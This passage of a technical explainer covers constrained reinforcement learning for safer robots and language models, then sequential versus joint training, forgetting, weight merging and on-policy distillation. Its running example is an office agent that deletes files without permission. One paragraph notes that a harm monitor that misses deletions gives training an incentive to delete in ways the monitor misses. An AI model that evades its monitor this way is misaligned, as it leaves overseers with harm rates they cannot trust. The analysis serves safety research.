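Robots give a clearer test, because a simulator can record every collision and nobody has to train a model to judge harm. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The robot had to find, pick up and fetch objects in simulated houses. Hitting something or disturbing an object unrelated to the task counted as a safety violation.

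The constrained robot's total costs were 83.58% lower on average than those of a robot trained only on task success. Its success rate was 3.85% higher in relative terms, or about three percentage points. The limit therefore did not reduce success in these tasks, possibly because a robot that keeps bumping into furniture also fails more often. Higher costs were associated with failure in the task-only robot. The constrained robot was also much safer when the researchers made the tasks practically impossible, with an average cost of 2.20 compared with 71.68.

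Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the task-only robot's cost, after trying others on the object-finding task.

| Limit, as a share of the task-only cost | Limit | Measured cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 5.80 | 5.91 | 0.87 |

Loosening the limit from 20% to 50% more than tripled the harm and raised the success rate by one percentage point. The multiplier also did better than fixed penalties of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, none of which matched its success rate while meeting the 20% limit. The grid was again coarse, with each penalty ten times the last.

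The limit holds only for situations like those in training. When the researchers changed the colours in the houses, the object-finding robot's safety cost rose from 1.85 to 3.10, and with new lighting to 2.49. Both exceed the limit of 2.32 but are far below the task-only robot's 11.6. A robot trained with the same multiplier in simple single rooms, without the hazards, did worse still, with a cost of 5.01 in the full test. In training, it had met few of the dangers the limit was supposed to cover.

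### How harm and helpfulness change with λ

A method that chooses between finished answers shows the effect of λ without the instability of training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call their method LARA. It leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. In its main form, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and LARA returns the one with the highest value of

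helpfulness reward − λ × cost

Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a cautious one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.4 the detailed answer scores higher, 2.6 to 2.4, and at λ = 0.6 the cautious one scores higher, 2.6 to 2.4.

LARA uses a small set of calibration prompts to find λ. For a given λ, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp((reward − λ × cost) ÷ β) and rescales. Chittepu and colleagues prove that raising λ never raises this policy's average cost. LARA can therefore repeatedly halve a range of values until it finds the λ that just meets the limit, with no second player to cause a cycle.

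On Llama-3.2-3B with a limit of −4 on the average cost, where lower costs are safer, the calibrated λ was about 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. The next table shows how λ changed with the limit when LARA chose from 20 answers.

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Resulting average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
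| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

A limit of −3.00 doesn't reduce the reward, because the most helpful answers already meet it. As the limit tightens, the reward lost for each unit of cost reduction rises steeply. At −4.50, lowering the cost by one more unit would reduce LARA's reward by about 17 units. At −5.00 no λ works, because the model doesn't produce enough sufficiently safe answers to choose from. A developer who had fixed λ in advance would not see how close the limit was to being impossible to meet.

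The improvement may be partly specific to the scoring models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, because its two ratings were strongly correlated (0.73), while the scores from the reward and cost models used for evaluation were nearly independent (0.13). This explanation is plausible, but those evaluation models came from the Safe RLHF project, which uses the same kind of preference data as LARA's own scoring models, so they are not a fully independent check. Training with Safe RLHF also gave a better overall trade-off than selecting answers with LARA.

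### What a limit on average harm allows

An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose 95% of a model's answers have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of +15. The average cost is −3.05, which meets Safe RLHF's limit of −3 even though one answer in 20 is very harmful, because the extra caution of the other answers offsets the harm. A harm rate has no negative values to offset harm, but it can still hide severity. For example, it counts the loss of a temporary file and the loss of a customer database as one unpermitted deletion each.

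Training under an average limit doesn't always leave such a tail. In SafeVLA, the constrained robot's worst rollout had 1/35 the safety cost of the task-only robot's worst, though nothing in the objective required the worst case to improve.

The measurement of harm can also be wrong. On a balanced test set, Safe RLHF's combined cost model correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or harmful. If a monitor misses 30% of the office agent's unpermitted deletions, a measured harm rate of 5% means a true harm rate of about 7%. Training may widen this gap, because missed deletions carry no penalty and a higher λ strengthens the incentive to delete in ways the monitor misses. A weighted sum has the same weakness. For file safety, a log of file operations is likely to be much more reliable than a model's rating of the transcript.

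Someone must still choose d, and researchers have often chosen it to suit the model. Zhang and colleagues set their limit relative to an earlier robot. Chittepu and colleagues used a limit of −4 for Llama but +0.8 for a Qwen model, because the Qwen model started with higher costs. Choosing a limit this way is not very different from tuning a weight. Limits are most useful when their units mean something outside training, as in a limit of one unpermitted deletion in 10,000 rollouts.

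Limits that low are hard to train on. In a batch of 1,000 rollouts, an agent that deletes files at exactly the allowed rate will usually show no deletions, so λ will drift down until a deletion happens and then jump. Testing the finished model is also hard, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rollouts, even if none of them includes a deletion.

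Finally, the argument with the opponent assumed that the model finds the best response to each λ, but it might not, because neural network training is non-convex. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, acknowledge that in a related problem a Lagrangian then guarantees neither the best solution nor one that exactly meets the limits. The SafeVLA robot that exceeded its limit of 5.80 with a measured cost of 5.91 is a mild example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes the same criticism of Safe RLHF and proposes requiring the model to meet its limit with high statistical confidence.

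### Limits on single answers and single steps

Counting only the part of each cost above zero stops safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. In the example with costs of −4 and +15, the safe answers then contribute nothing, and the average excess is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. Requiring an average excess of zero restores the limit Dai and colleagues started from, which applied to every answer. But the excess is never negative, so λ can never fall. No policy can get below a limit of zero either, which violates an assumption of the convergence proof.

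A fixed penalty can also enforce a limit if it applies only to the excess. Let the office agent's score be

task success − K × max(0, harm − 0.25)

Policy A then scores 0.90 − 0.15K, while B still scores 0.68 and C still scores 0.50. For any K above 1.47, B scores highest. So a limit doesn't need a moving multiplier, and a term in the sum can act as a limit if it is not linear. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for language models. The developer has to make K large enough, but K doesn't need to be exactly right, as λ does.

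For agents that act over many steps, the limit can apply to each step. If the office agent is allowed 0.2 expected deletions over a 20-step rollout, it could have no chance of deleting anything for 19 steps and then a 20% chance at the last. A limit of 0.01 at every step allows the same total but prevents the risk from being concentrated in one step. The per-step limit is still an average over rollouts, so it limits how likely a deletion is at each step but not how bad it is.

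Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, go further and aim for no violations at any point during training. Their algorithm covers limits on whole rollouts and on single steps. It works with what it doesn't yet know in two opposite ways:

- it estimates rewards optimistically, so that it tries promising actions;
- it estimates costs pessimistically, so that it runs a policy only if even a high estimate of the cost is within the limit.

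The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limits. The gap to the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rollouts, so halving the gap takes four times as many rollouts.

"Zero violation" here means that no policy has an expected cost above its limit, though individual rollouts can still exceed it. The algorithm has to start from a known policy that is strictly within the limits, and the basic version must also know that policy's costs. An office agent could start by asking permission for everything. If no safe starting policy is available, an extended version of the algorithm can look for one, but it incurs some violations, with a total that doesn't grow as training continues. A bigger obstacle is that the proof covers only problems with a finite list of states and actions, and its methods estimate how each action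 leads from one state to the next. A language model agent has far too many possible conversations and file systems to make those estimates.

### Strict priority

The safety-first rule from the dispute over scalar reward is also known as strict priority or lexicographic ordering. It is too strict if taken literally. An agent with a harm rate of 4.9% would rank above one with 5.0% even if it finished half as many jobs, and an agent that did nothing would rank above both.

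A more practical version treats all policies within the limit as equally safe. If at least one policy meets the limit, this gives the same answer as the constrained problem. If none does, the constrained problem has no solution and λ keeps rising, while the priority rule still selects the least harmful policy. A simple way to train with this rule is to follow only the harm gradient while the model breaks the limit, and only the task gradient otherwise. Near the limit, however, training can switch back and forth between the two.

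*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) applies a similar priority to each situation a robot meets instead of to its average behaviour. It trains a safety critic, a network that estimates how close the robot is to a state from which it can no longer avoid harm. Where the critic rates the robot as safe, training improves task reward; near unsafe states, it teaches the robot to recover. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA's measured unsafe behaviour was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. These large improvements on both measures suggest that a single λ is too crude for all situations. But the critic learns from safety scores that another AI model assigns to images, so the method still depends on fallible estimates of harm.

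None of these training methods makes a forbidden action impossible. *VLSA* (2025) argues that RL tends to treat safety as a soft objective, so it adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs. A coding agent's sandbox has the same role, but it has no information about which files inside the permitted folder the user still needs, so the agent has to learn when to ask.

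## Is it better to train on objectives together or one after another?

In the most complete direct comparison so far, which tried every order of three domains, joint training had the highest average score. Training in stages scored anywhere from slightly to far below it, depending on the order. But joint training has to be rerun in full to add a skill, which takes a lot of compute, and some strong models were trained in stages. The choice therefore depends partly on how much each stage damages the skills learned before it.

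### How later training erases earlier skills

In joint training, every update includes a gradient from each objective. If the office agent starts to get worse at file safety, the file-safety gradient grows and counteracts the decline. In sequential training, the second stage follows only the second objective's gradient, so nothing corrects the damage this stage does to the first skill.

Suppose the agent has two parameters, x and y, which both start at 0, and two losses:

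file safety: (x + y − 2)²

code: (x − 3)²

Both losses are zero at x = 3 and y = −1, so one model can have both skills. If the developer trains on file safety first, the gradient moves x and y equally and the agent stops at (1, 1). Training on code then moves only x, because y has no effect on the code loss. The agent ends at (3, 1), and its file-safety loss rises from 0 to 4.

Training on code first takes the agent to (3, 0), and training on file safety next takes it to (2.5, −0.5). This leaves a code loss of 0.25, which is one sixteenth of the damage done in the opposite order.

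A test for conflicting gradients would miss the problem at first, because the file-safety loss is at its minimum when the code stage begins, so its gradient is zero. Moving x by a distance d then raises that loss by d², so a step of 0.2 adds 0.04 while the full move of 2 adds 4. In a real network, once training on the old objective has converged, the harm also grows roughly with the square of the distance, though some directions are much more harmful than others.

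### Replay, penalties, small steps and on-policy data

Developers have several ways to protect the earlier skill. The table applies three of them to the example, starting from (1, 1).

| Second stage | Final x | Final y | Code loss | File-safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Code only, stopped halfway | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code, with an equal penalty on squared distance from (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
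| Code, with replayed file-safety examples | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Replay mixes old training examples into the new stage, which makes that stage partly joint training. It is the only defence here that reaches the point where both losses are zero, because only replay uses information about what file safety requires. Replaying SFT data is easy, but replaying RL requires keeping the old environments and graders running, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, consider impractical for many agents.

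DeepSeek used a form of replay for its reasoning model R1. After RL on reasoning problems, it returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 non-reasoning examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the non-reasoning data came from the SFT set for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Restarting from the base model also discarded any damage that earlier stages had done to the model's parameters.

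A KL penalty works like the distance penalty in the table, but it penalizes changes in the model's outputs, and only on the current stage's prompts. During a coding stage, it therefore discourages changes in how the agent answers coding requests and only indirectly protects its behavior on other tasks, such as tidying a folder.

A small learning rate keeps the model close to its starting point only if the developer doesn't compensate by training for more steps. In the example, a model trained at a smaller rate for enough steps still ends at (3, 1).

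On-policy data are attempts that the current model has just produced, as in most RL. Suppose the agent already fixes a certain bug in 40% of its attempts. It can reach 100% by keeping the successful attempts in their existing proportions and dropping the rest. This is the smallest change that makes it always succeed, with a KL divergence from the starting model of ln(1 ÷ 0.4) = 0.92. Suppose instead that SFT teaches it to always fix the bug with a method it would have used only 1% of the time. It also reaches 100%, but the divergence is at least ln(1 ÷ 0.01) = 4.6. RL tends to stay closer to the starting model because it works from what the model already does, though it may not find the nearest solution.

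This account fits the measurements by Wang and colleagues, who found that SFT typically changed their model's parameters three to seven times as much as RL did. However, RL alone can still do a lot of damage if the stages come in a bad order.

### Every order of three domains

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Every stage used GRPO, with 5,000 problems per domain. They trained on the domains one after another in all six possible orders, trained jointly on the mixed data, and trained a separate model for each domain. The table shows accuracy in percent.

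| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Separate models | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic → mathematics → science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics → logic → science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics → science → logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic → science → mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
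| Science → logic → mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science → mathematics → logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

(The paper prints an average of 69.99 for the best order, but its three scores average 69.3.)

A developer who picked an order at random would expect an average of 63.8, about eight points below joint training. The best order was only 2.6 points behind joint training and beat it on mathematics. In a second set of experiments, Yang and colleagues replaced the logic problems with a broader collection of puzzles. Joint training again scored highest, at 47.7, compared with 47.0 for the best order and 41.4 for the worst. Its lead over the best order is too small to mean much, since the results have no error ranges.

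Whether mathematics comes before science explains most of the differences between orders. In both sets, all three orders with mathematics before science beat all three with science before mathematics. When the researchers trained on just these two domains, mathematics followed by science scored 83.3 on mathematics and 40.8 on science, while the reverse order scored 77.8 and 25.4. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 on science, so adding the later mathematics stage lowered that score by about 13 points.

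That drop looks like ordinary forgetting, but the logic scores don't. Logic scores were highest when the model trained on logic first (87.3 and 81.7), lower when it came second (83.0 and 76.2) and lowest when it came last (75.9 and 63.8). When logic came last, no later stage could have overwritten it, so the earlier stages must have made it harder to learn. Replaying old examples would not obviously fix that. Yang and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. One possibility is that earlier RL made the model's attempts less varied, leaving fewer differences between rollouts for GRPO to learn from.

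Plain joint training did less well in Cai and colleagues' experiments with mathematics and chat, where it did worse than the better of the two sequential orders on both models. But the better order was different for each model, so a developer would have had to try both orders to know which to use.

### A comparison that favours stages

Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem (2026), in *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning*, reported a much larger advantage for sequential training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 4,243 Reddit posts to identify the mental health problem, emotions and sentiment (positive or negative) in each post. They used SFT and updated only a small set of added parameters. The scores are micro-F1, which equals accuracy for the first and last tasks.

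| Training | Mental health problem | Emotions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem → emotions → sentiment | 0.762 | 0.439 | 0.864 |
| Emotions → problem → sentiment | 0.626 | 0.605 | 0.946 |
| Joint | 0.195 | 0.545 | 0.774 |

The joint model labelled most posts as anxiety and never correctly identified depression, bipolar disorder or suicide risk. Bhat and colleagues attribute this to interference between the tasks.

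However, the joint model also had a harder format, because it had to give all three answers in one reply while the sequential models answered one question at a time. Before any fine-tuning, the original Llama model scored 0.619 on mental health problems when asked about them alone and 0.009 when asked for all three answers together, so the format caused a collapse even without joint training. A fairer test would keep the three separate prompts and mix them within each batch. The study had only one run of each kind, so it gives little reason to prefer sequential training in general, though it adds to the evidence that order matters.

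### Choosing an order by measuring interference

The number of possible training orders grows from six with three domains to 720 with six. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a way to choose an order that takes less compute than testing them all. Their method, SocialRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to negotiate for a user in six settings, such as haggling over second-hand goods, scheduling a meeting or agreeing the terms of a job. A score of 1 is the best result available to the user.

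They first trained a separate model on each domain and tested it on all six. The table shows, for four of the domains, how training on one changed the original model's score on another. Craigslist and Marketplace are both about prices.

| Trained on | Craigslist | Marketplace | Job interview | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | – | +0.317 | −0.032 | −0.035 |
| Marketplace | +0.184 | – | −0.108 | −0.033 |
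| Job interview | +0.010 | −0.013 | – | +0.072 |
| Calendar | −0.151 | −0.002 | −0.168 | – |

Training on Calendar did the most harm to other domains, so Hua and colleagues put it first, before the model had learned skills that this training might overwrite. They put Craigslist directly before Marketplace because training on Craigslist affected Marketplace more than the reverse. Job interview went last because training on other domains tended to damage it. The two remaining domains, both about dividing up items, went after Calendar.

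With this order, the final model averaged 0.627 over the six domains, slightly above the 0.619 that the six separate models averaged on their own domains. A random order gave about 0.58. An order designed to be bad, with job interview first and Calendar last, gave 0.562.

These results support measuring interference before choosing an order, but not very strongly. Hua and colleagues tried only one random order, and their error ranges come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training. About four fifths of the lead over the random order came from Calendar, where the order based on measured interference scored 0.742 and the random order scored 0.541.

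The measurements also did not predict the training results. Training on Calendar had looked likely to lower the Craigslist score, but the score was still 0.614 after the Calendar stage. It then fell to 0.489 during the two item-dividing stages, which had seemed almost harmless. This is probably because the table measures effects on the original model, while every staged run started from a model already trained with SFT to bargain on Craigslist. Interference can change as the model learns, so a table from the start of training is only a rough guide.

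The way Hua and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep provided part of the protection, as well as the order. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on all the domains it had trained on so far, and at the end of each stage they kept the version with the best average score. Each stage could run for 200 steps, but two of the six kept the version from step 40. This works like the halfway stop in the two-parameter example, except that test scores determine where to stop.

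### DeepSeek's single stage and NVIDIA's cascade

DeepSeek trained R1 in two separate RL stages, but for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) it combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences into a single RL stage to avoid forgetting. RL cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. The model performed about as well as GPT-5 on reasoning tests and slightly worse than Gemini 3.0 Pro. Joint RL can therefore produce a strong general model at large scale, though this result alone doesn't show that separate stages would have been worse.

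NVIDIA made the opposite choice. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any token. After SFT, it went through these stages:

1. RL on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.
2. Joint RL on science questions, tool use and structured output.
3. Distillation from earlier versions of the model, to recover lost skills.
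4. RL on human preferences.
5. RL on long documents.
6. RL on competitive programming.
7. RL on software engineering.

The team gives three reasons for training in stages. First, it says RL stages rarely damage earlier skills and sometimes improve them. Second, each domain can have its own settings. Third, rollouts within a stage take similar amounts of time to produce and check, so processors spend less time waiting for the slowest ones.

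Training on checkable instructions made the model's answers less appealing to people, but training on human preferences barely affected how well it followed instructions. The team therefore trained on instructions first, so that the preference stage could make the answers more appealing again. Hua and colleagues used similar reasoning when they put Calendar first. In an earlier version of the recipe, instruction training came later, and the NVIDIA team says that the best order changes with the model and its data.

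*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also gives conditions for training on domains together. Its second stage combined about 55% science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. These domains had similar response lengths and checking times, and the team saw no loss on its benchmarks from mixing them. But adding other domains to the long-document stage lowered scores on unrelated tests, so the team used only long documents in that stage.

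The recipe includes most of the defences against forgetting. Training was strictly on-policy, with one update for each set of rollouts. The learning rate was three millionths in the four RL stages before programming. Those stages were short, from about 180 steps for instructions to about 30 each for human preferences and long documents. To protect other skills, the team used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.03 in the preference stage, but set it to zero in the other three stages. We can infer from these settings what the team thought was sensible, but not how much each one helped.

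The claim that stages rarely cause damage also needs qualifying. The same report describes noticeable swings in scores during training and says that a good order doesn't fully prevent skills from drifting. Some RL stages made the model's outputs less varied and its reasoning shorter, which could hurt mathematics. For the distillation stage, the best mathematics teacher was the model from before any RL. Learning from it raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, matching the teacher, so the two earlier RL stages had apparently lowered the score by about two points. The loss was small, but the team added the distillation stage to recover such losses.

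### How much do real pipelines forget?

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for forgetting in nearly 30 pairs of released models, each consisting of a model before and after some further training. They counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly afterwards. Average scores can hide these losses. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after training, but 12 correct answers have become wrong and 12 wrong answers have become correct. The average hasn't changed, yet the model may have forgotten 12 facts. Some of those were probably lucky guesses the first time, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the flips due to chance:

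(share wrong before ÷ (options − 1)) × share wrong after

Here this is (0.30 ÷ 3) × 0.30 = 3%, which leaves 9% forgotten.

Forgetting below 10% counts here as low, 10% to 20% as moderate, and more than that as high. Most forgetting was low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less. Models trained on a broad mix of reasoning problems also forgot less than those trained narrowly on code, which fits the case for joint training and replay. But these were finished models from different developers, so they differed in more than the breadth of their training data.

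In some of the losses, the model still had the knowledge but failed to use it. Some code-trained models answered with a number when the question asked for the letter of an option, or put the answer inside a program. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure can't distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it no longer produces in the expected way.

*ACLArena* found much heavier forgetting. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four stages: mathematics, searching for information, customer service for an online shop, and following instructions. They used RL in every stage, and ran SFT before it for search and customer service. The table gives scores on one test for each skill and on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge.

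| After | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Instructions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 | 79.0 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 | 79.2 |
| Customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 67.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 79.5 |

The customer service stage erased nearly all the earlier gains in mathematics and search. The instruction stage then raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5 without any search training. Much of this recovery may have been ordinary transfer, because instruction training also raised the untrained model's search score, from 13.3 to 26.4. Mathematics recovered less, but its recovery is better evidence that the earlier skill survived the customer service stage, because instruction training alone lowered the untrained model's mathematics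 score to zero.

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues took solutions the model wrote after the mathematics stage and checked whether later versions would choose the same tokens. The mathematics-stage model had been nearly certain of its choice at about 95% of positions, and the final model chose the same token at 99.7% of them. At the other positions, it did so only 67% of the time. A long solution contains many uncertain steps, and a few bad choices can ruin it. The final model's mathematics score had fallen by more than half, even though it preferred a different token at only about 2% of positions overall.

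The same measurements are evidence that on-policy training does less damage. Agreement at the uncertain positions was 73.8% after SFT on search and still 73.8% after RL on search. It fell to 67.2% after SFT on customer service and stayed there after RL on customer service. Nearly all the measured change in these two stages therefore came from SFT. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from SFT and RL, though the models they compared also differed in other ways. *When Domains Interact* used only RL and still found large losses from training on domains in a bad order. On-policy data probably reduces forgetting, but a developer can't rely on it to prevent it.

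Replay also gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained a specialist on each skill, collected its successful transcripts, and ran a final round of SFT on all of them together. The mathematics score rose from 10.2 to 22.3 and search from 33.5 to 48.3. But instruction following fell from 84.8 to 53.6, even though it had more examples than any other skill, and customer service fell from 29.6 to 22.3. A likely cause of the losses is the large parameter changes that SFT makes. Missing examples can't explain them, because the replayed data covered every skill.

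*ACLArena* tested one model and one order, with no joint RL for comparison, so the losses might be much smaller with a better order. Its results don't contradict those of Harmon and colleagues, who mostly tested knowledge from pre-training rather than skills from an earlier RL stage. In Wang and colleagues' run, the knowledge score ended at 79.5, higher than after any earlier stage, but the mathematics score had lost most of its gain. A developer who checked only general knowledge at the end would have missed the loss in mathematics.

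## Can specialists be trained separately and combined afterwards?

Yes, in several recent models a single student nearly matched each of the specialists it was distilled from, and sometimes beat them. Separate training also avoids the forgetting that later stages cause, because no specialist goes through another's training. But the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each specialist when combining them. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert describes training specialists in parallel and then distilling them as the recipe now emerging in industry, and says that the field has not accepted a purely sequential cascade as the state of the art.

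### Adding up the specialists' changes

Weight merging is the cheapest way to combine specialists, because it needs no further training. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, start from the change that fine-tuning made to each parameter, which they call a task vector:

τ = θ(specialist) − θ(start)

The merged model is the starting model plus a scaled sum of these changes:

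θ(merged) = θ(start) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ)

The developer chooses λ by trying several values on held-out data. With λ = 1/k, the result is the plain average of the specialists. The specialists must share an architecture and normally a starting model, because averaging networks with unrelated training histories can produce a network that loses what both had learned.

When Ilharco and colleagues merged image classifiers, merging two kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2%. One reason merging can work is that the task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so adding one hardly moved the model along another. A change can also have a negative weight. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary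 text almost as well as before.

Interference grows as more models join the merge. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found two causes: small, unimportant changes dilute important ones, and specialists push the same parameter in opposite directions. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim each specialist's changes, keeping the largest (typically the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero.
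2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros.

Suppose the office agent has three parameters, x, y and z, and three specialists. Trimming here keeps the two largest changes in each specialist.

| Change from the starting model | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code specialist | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
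| Travel specialist | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| File-safety specialist | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Plain average | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.60 |

Averaging shrinks the code specialist's change to x by two thirds, although the other two specialists barely changed x. TIES keeps the full change. The code and travel specialists raise z by a total of 1.2 and the file-safety specialist lowers it by 0.9, so TIES raises z and discards the file-safety change, even though it was the largest single change in the table. TIES chooses the direction based on the size of the changes without measuring their importance, so a developer would have to test the merged agent to find out whether it still asks before deleting.

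On T5-large, a language model, TIES averaged 76.9 across tasks, compared with 73.3 for the scaled sum and 59.6 for plain averaging. The separate specialists averaged 88.8, so merging with TIES still lost 11.9 points. On the smaller T5-base, with no held-out data for choosing the settings, TIES scored 69.7, below the scaled sum's 73.2.

### Learning from specialists token by token

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own answers, with the specialists as teachers. Each update goes as follows:

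1. The student answers a prompt.
2. A routing rule picks the specialist for that prompt's domain.
3. The specialist processes the student's answer and computes, at every position, the probabilities it would have given each possible next token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's, which stay fixed.

The usual measure of distance is the reverse KL divergence. At one position it is

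KL(student ‖ specialist) = Σ student(v) × log(student(v) ÷ specialist(v))

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Training lowers the average over all positions in the student's answers.

Suppose the office agent has found an old folder and can either delete it or ask. The student gives deleting a probability of 0.6 and asking 0.4, while the file-safety specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.6 × log 6 + 0.4 × log(0.4 ÷ 0.9) = 0.75. "Reverse" means that the average uses the student's probabilities, so the penalty is heaviest when the student often does something the specialist would almost never do. Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that the reverse divergence also suits training on the student's own answers, because those answers are samples from the student's distribution.

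Training the student to copy the specialist's finished answers would be simpler, but those answers don't show how to recover from the student's own mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a classic result that small errors on an expert's examples can, in the worst case, make a student's total error grow with the square of the task's length. This happens because each error leads to situations the examples never covered. On-policy distillation gives feedback in those situations, but the feedback may be poor because the specialist's own training may not have included such mistakes.

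### Why feedback on every token is faster

In GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the office agent writes 8,000 tokens and fails, the reward doesn't show which tokens caused the failure. A group of 16 such rollouts yields only 16 rewards, whereas in distillation a specialist can score all 128,000 tokens. Many of these scores are close to zero because the student and specialist mostly agree, but the others show where the student should change. Distillation can also teach the student when all 16 rollouts fail, a case in which the reward gives GRPO no training signal.

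The distillation stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* shows the speed-up. Yang and colleagues used three teachers: an SFT model, used for mathematics; a copy of that model trained with RL from human feedback; and a version of it from after the early RL stages. They compared distillation against RL from human feedback on ArenaHard v2, where a judge model rates answers to difficult prompts.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
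|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RL from human feedback | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RL from human feedback | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation transfers a skill quickly once a specialist has it. It scored 85.5 on hard prompts after 52 steps, while RL scored 80.7 after 160. The RL score had already peaked by then, so more steps would probably not have closed the gap. The two methods tied on creative writing, but distillation took a third as many steps. The 52 steps don't include training the teachers, one of which was itself produced by RL from human feedback.

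Yang and colleagues scored only the token that the student had actually chosen, with an advantage of

log specialist(token) − log student(token)

In the folder example, this is −1.79 if the student deletes and +0.81 if it asks. The average over the student's choices equals minus the divergence, so each individual value is correct on average but noisy. A negative value lowers the probability of a bad token without identifying a better one. If the student almost never asks, a penalty for deleting does little to make it ask and may shift probability to moving the folder.

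In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), feedback on the sampled token alone raised the average score of a model that handles images and text by 0.5 points after 50 updates. Comparing the 16 most likely tokens, or the whole vocabulary, raised it by 1.7 to 2.0 points. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, used only sampled tokens because sending even the top 64 probabilities for answers of up to 256,000 tokens would overload the lab's network. It reports that this was enough for stable training, but that doesn't rule out a lower final score.

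Closer imitation doesn't always improve performance. In the main run by Chang and colleagues, the distillation loss was still falling at update 200, but benchmark scores had stopped rising at about update 50.

### Beam's two specialists

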